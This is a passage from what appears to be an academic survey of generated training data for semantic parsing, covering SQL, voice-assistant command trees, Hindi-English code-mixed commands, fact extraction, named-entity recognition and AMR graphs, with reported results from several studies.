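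Counting identical programs doesn't detect different programs that share a structure. For example, queries for Smith's Friday courses and Lind's Monday courses differ only in their values, so a parser that has seen one barely needs to combine parts in a new way to produce the other. Oren and colleagues split their data to exclude such cases, which makes their result the most convincing. Even with their split, a test template may differ from a generated one by a single condition.

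Cai and colleagues checked their training data against BIRD's development set and found no identical questions and no shared run of 13 words. The SQL queries weren't close copies either. Memorised wording is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on BIRD. But the two sets use different databases, so queries with the same skeleton would contain different names and could pass the check. The method is meant to supply missing structures, and it did increase the overlap: the training data contained 91.6% of the three-keyword sequences in the development queries, up from 69.4%. The gain therefore can't be credited to recombination alone.

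A parser's ability to recombine what it has seen also has limits. In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) split queries into separate decisions, such as a count, a join or a filter, and generated test questions at measured distances from a set of BIRD examples. The examples helped less as the distance grew, whether the parser trained on them or saw them in its prompt. Most of the benefit was gone once about three-quarters of a question's logic was new. In a query with a count, a join and two filters, only one of the four decisions would then be familiar. The examples came from BIRD's human data, so generated pairs might stop helping at a different distance.

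## Do the findings hold for other languages and other structured outputs?

Researchers can run a generated query on a database to see whether it fails and whether it returns the same result as another query. Many other structured outputs, such as lists of facts or graphs of a sentence's meaning, cannot be run. Software can check only their form, for example whether every bracket closes and every label exists. Researchers need a person or another model to check whether the structure matches the text.

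### Filling gaps in commands to voice assistants

Many voice assistants turn a command into a tree of intents and slots. An intent is what the user wants, and a slot holds a detail of the request.

```text
command:   Is there snow on Route 66?
tree:      [get_road_condition Is there [condition snow] on [path Route 66]]
template:  [get_road_condition ____ [condition ____] ____ [path ____]]
```

The tree contains every word of the command, so deleting the labels leaves the command. Tran and Tan (2020), in *Generating Synthetic Data for Task-Oriented Semantic Parsing with Hierarchical Representations*, used this to generate a command and its tree together. They replaced the words in human-labelled trees with gaps and had BART fill them in, which is close to what BART was trained to do in pretraining. From a template like the one above, BART produced "Are the roads slick on 190", with "slick"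 and "190" in the right slots.

When Tran and Tan mixed these commands with about 30,000 human ones, accuracy fell by 1.13%. They then kept a generated command only if a second parser, trained on the human data, produced exactly the same tree. With the filtered commands, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.3% for a parser based on BART and from 84.8% to 85.7% for a parser with another design. GAZP's SQL pairs also did harm until a round-trip check filtered them, and Tran and Tan's result shows that such a check can work without a database. Their check is stricter because it cannot compare results, so it rejects a different tree even if both trees would give the same result.

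The generated commands had new wording but no new structures, because every template came from the human data. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on templates that occurred fewer than five times in training, but by only 0.7 points on templates that never occurred. With 6,000 human commands, overall accuracy rose more, from 72.2% to 74.3%.

### Commands that mix Hindi and English

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, but most training data for assistants is in English. In *CST5*, Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2022) started with English commands that already had trees. Native speakers rewrote some of them in a mix of Hindi and English, copying numbered brackets that marked the slots so that software could transfer the tree to the new wording. The researchers then trained the language model mT5 on these rewrites and used it to rewrite up to 173,000 more commands.

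The only automatic filter checked the brackets. People then judged samples of the output, in percent:

| Who rewrote the command | Natural | Same meaning as the English |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.2 | 97.7 |
| mT5, 13 billion parameters | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| mT5, 300 million parameters | 86.1 | 43.7 |

The larger model wrote almost as naturally as people did, but about one in ten of its commands no longer had the original meaning. For example, "How long is left before my alarm goes off?" became a natural question about when the alarm would go off. The filter would not catch this change if the brackets were correct.

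A parser trained on 100 human rewrites and the generated commands got about 60% of test commands exactly right, as many as one trained on 2,000 human rewrites alone. This comparison favors the generated data, because the generated commands were paired with trees that people had written for thousands of the English commands, and the second parser did not train on those commands. A fairer comparison would have trained the second parser on both the rewrites and the original English. The raters judged output from models trained on 3,000 rewrites, so the quality of the generated data behind the 100-rewrite result is unknown.

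The method also worked for Spanish mixed with English, though Agarwal and colleagues tested only weather requests. With 100 human examples, generated commands raised accuracy from 69.2% to 77.8%.

### Facts written as text

Josifoski and colleagues provide the clearest example of structure-first generation outside SQL. They had GPT-3.5 models write texts for sets of Wikidata facts. To choose facts that belonged together, they followed Wikidata's links from entity to entity and favoured entities already in the set.

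They checked the method by hand on 50 fact sets from REBEL, an older dataset that had matched facts to existing text automatically. Only 29% of the facts expressed in REBEL's texts were on the accompanying lists. The figure was 85% for texts written by the better of two GPT-3.5 models and 57% for texts written by the other. The weaker model wrote all 1.8 million training texts, so the training data was much cleaner than REBEL but still expressed many unlisted facts.

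The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of extracted facts that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of right facts that the model extracted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Micro-F1 pools all the facts, so common types of fact affect it most. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. The real texts are 360 REBEL examples that the researchers relabelled by hand.

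| Training data and model | Generated text, micro | Generated text, macro | Real text, micro | Real text, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, 220 million parameters | 34.6 | 13.9 | 62.2 | 33.3 |
| Generated, 220 million | 91.4 | 93.1 | 48.1 | 33.1 |
| Generated, 770 million | 93.0 | 95.0 | 61.3 | 51.0 |

The paper's main gains, of 57 and 79 points, are on generated text. On real text, the small model trained on generated data scored 14 points lower than the REBEL-trained model by micro-F1 and no better by macro-F1. The REBEL-trained model had an advantage on the real text because its training data contained the same common types of fact. The larger model trained on generated data did much better on rare types, but there is no REBEL-trained model of that size to compare it with.

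Josifoski and colleagues attribute part of the gap to sentences like "He plays the guitar", which doesn't name a person Wikidata could list. The generated texts were written to contain only facts that fit the format, so the model never learned to leave out facts that don't.

### Names of people, places and other things

In named-entity recognition, a simpler task, a system finds the names in a text and labels each with a type, such as person or political party. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about using generated data for it.

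*GUIDEX* (De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label about 10,000 real web documents. For each document, the model summarised the main points, organised them, defined suitable types in Python, and listed the examples it found. Software then ran the Python and rejected undefined types, which is a kind of execution but does not show whether a label is true.

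An 8-billion-parameter model was then trained on the result. Without human data, its average F1 on seven unfamiliar subjects and sources rose from 30.1 to 37.1, but its F1 on film questions fell from 40.9 to 31.6. When training ended with a stage on human data, the average rose from 62.8 to 64.2. That gain is about as large as the variation between runs, and two of the seven scores fell slightly.

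Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, had language models write both the sentences and the labels in 11 languages. Each prompt contained ten existing examples. GPT-4's output was in the right format 97% of the time, but a 32-billion-parameter multilingual model managed only 12%. The researchers trained recognisers from scratch and also gave some a head start with human data in a related language. These are the F1 scores for three African languages, with 100 human examples or about 4,700 from GPT-4:

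| Language | From scratch, human | From scratch, GPT-4 | Head start, human | Head start, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Yoruba | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Kamath and Vajjala conclude that a little human data with a head start always does better than generated data. The Yoruba figures are an exception at this size, but with 5,000 human examples the scores were 0.81 to 0.86, far above any score from GPT-4's data. More worryingly, recognisers with a head start often did better before training on generated data than after it. They could already find many names, and the generated examples seem to have introduced new mistakes.

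### Meaning graphs and their machine-made labels

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) writes a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. "Smith teaches optics" might look like this:

```text
(t / teach-01
   :ARG0 (p / person :name (n / name :op1 "Smith"))
   :ARG1 (o / optics))
```

`ARG0` marks the teacher and `ARG1` the subject taught. "Optics is taught by Smith" has the same graph. The usual measure of how well two graphs match is Smatch, an F1 score over small pieces of the graphs, given here out of 100. Two human annotators' graphs of the same news text score about 83 against each other.

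AMR researchers usually take real sentences and have an existing parser produce the graphs. In *Neural AMR*, Konstas, Iyer and colleagues (2017) trained a parser on about 17,000 human graphs and used it to label news sentences. They trained it again on those sentences and then on the human graphs, and repeated the process with ten times as many sentences each time. Smatch rose from 55.5 with no machine labels to 59.3 with 200,000 sentences and 61.9 with 2 million, but only to 62.1 with 20 million. Researchers call such data "silver", a term that *Neural Semantic Parsing by Character-based Translation* (2017) used for machine labels with the poor graphs removed.

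In *Pushing the Limits of AMR Parsing with Self-Learning*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues (2020) generated training data in both directions, producing graphs from sentences and sentences from graphs. Training on machine-generated graphs for 85,000 real sentences raised Smatch by 0.7 and 0.8 points on two versions of the standard test. Training on machine-generated sentences for human-made graphs raised it by 0.4 and 0.5 points. The real sentences also brought new content, while the generated ones only reworded graphs the parser already had, so these results don't show that labelling real text is better in general.

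Their filter parsed both the generated sentence and the human original, then compared the two resulting graphs instead of comparing the generated sentence's graph with the human-annotated one. If the parser makes the same mistake on both sentences, a correct rewording can still pass, whereas an ordinary round-trip check would discard it. The filter still removed about 90% of the generated sentences.

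### Voting, and what a vote cannot supply

As AMR parsers improved, silver data helped them less. Earlier parsers had gained more than a point from it, but by 2021 the best ones gained about half a point. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Bayes Smatch Ensemble Distillation for AMR Parsing*, restored some of the benefit by having several parsers label each sentence. In the simplest version, they kept the graph $g$ that agreed best with all $M$ parsers' graphs $g_m$:

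$$\hat{g} = \arg\max_{g} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Smatch}(g, g_m)$$

Training the parser on 90,000 sentences with its own labels raised its score from 84.2 to 84.7, while using labels chosen by a vote among five models for the same sentences raised it to 85.3. If most of the models make the same mistake, the vote will select it, as with the similar rule used for SynSQL-2.5M's questions.

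The limit is clearest in an unfamiliar field. This table shows Smatch on biomedical text and on questions for a knowledge base.

| Added training data | Biomedical text | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 87.2 |
| Machine-labelled sentences | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| About 200 human-labelled sentences | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Both | 75.8 | 90.0 |

Machine labels did better than 200 human ones for questions, but for biomedical text, 201 human-labelled sentences did better than tens of thousands of machine-labelled ones. The parsers that produced the machine labels had never learned types such as "protein-segment", so they could not use them. The human-labelled sentences supplied many of the missing types and raised the score for names from 27 to 68.

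For other languages, the researchers machine-translated the English sentences and kept their graphs. Voted labels then added 2.1 to 2.6 points in German, Italian, Spanish and Chinese. For German, Italian and Chinese, however, translating the sentence into English and using the English parser worked even better. A team with a good translation system may therefore not need generated pairs in the new language.

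### Doubtful graphs and doubtful sentences

When a parser labels real text, the wording is natural but the structure may be wrong. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) gives an example where a student leaves in the sentence, but the teacher leaves in a strong parser's graph. Such errors barely lower the Smatch score. A graph with ten pieces still scores 90 if only the piece for who left is wrong.

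When a model writes text for an existing structure, the structure is usually sound, but the text may omit part of it or sound unnatural. If no user would ever write such a sentence, it may do less harm than a wrong graph for a real sentence, which teaches the parser a wrong answer to something people do write. But it then also teaches the parser little about real wording.

The choice depends on what a model can already do. GPT-3.5 could not produce Wikidata's exact names, so starting from the facts made sense, while AMR researchers had decent parsers and plenty of real text. Asking one model to generate both the text and its structure can fail badly when the structure is difficult. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026), open models wrote sentences together with grammar trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. On average,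 28% of the links needed repair before the trees were valid. The best parser trained on a full generated set got 24.9% of links right, compared with 93.2% for one trained on human-annotated trees. For the easier task of labelling each word's part of speech, the figures were 82% and 93%.

Those models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do much better. For AMR, Yuen and colleagues report that systems using GPT-4o still performed worse than a specialised parser from 2022. GPT-4o was more useful for correcting that parser's graphs, which raised Smatch from 80.0 to 82.2 on a set of difficult sentences. The researchers did not train a parser on the corrected graphs.

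### What recurs, and what has only been shown for SQL

Generated data helps most when human data is scarce, whatever the type of output. On biomedical text, adding machine-labelled data raised the score by 3.5 points when there were 201 human-labelled sentences, but by only 1.5 points when there were about 5,000. The benefit also tends to shrink as parsers improve, for both AMR and SQL. Scores on generated text can be badly misleading, as the fact-extraction results show.

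The advice to finish with human data also has support outside SQL. *Graph Pre-training for AMR Parsing and Generation* (2022) found that silver graphs helped in pretraining, but that fine-tuning on them brought no improvement. Mixing generated and human data can also help, as it did with Tran and Tan's filtered commands.

The amount of human data that generated pairs can replace differs between tasks. On Spider, generated data could replace hundreds of human pairs, but in biomedical AMR a few hundred human sentences were more useful than all the machine labels. The generator must already cover the field's vocabulary or have a source for it, such as a database schema.

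The evidence that faithful questions matter more than fluent ones comes mainly from SQL, where Wu and colleagues and Sterbentz and colleagues kept the queries fixed and changed the wording. The CST5 experiments come close to this comparison, but the larger model produced both more usable commands and more accurate ones, so the effects of quality and quantity cannot be separated. The large benefit of worked solutions has been measured only for SQL, and reinforcement learning on generated pairs is untested in these other tasks. It would not need execution, because a score such as Smatch can serve as the reward, but a parser could then get most of the reward for a graph in which the wrong person leaves.
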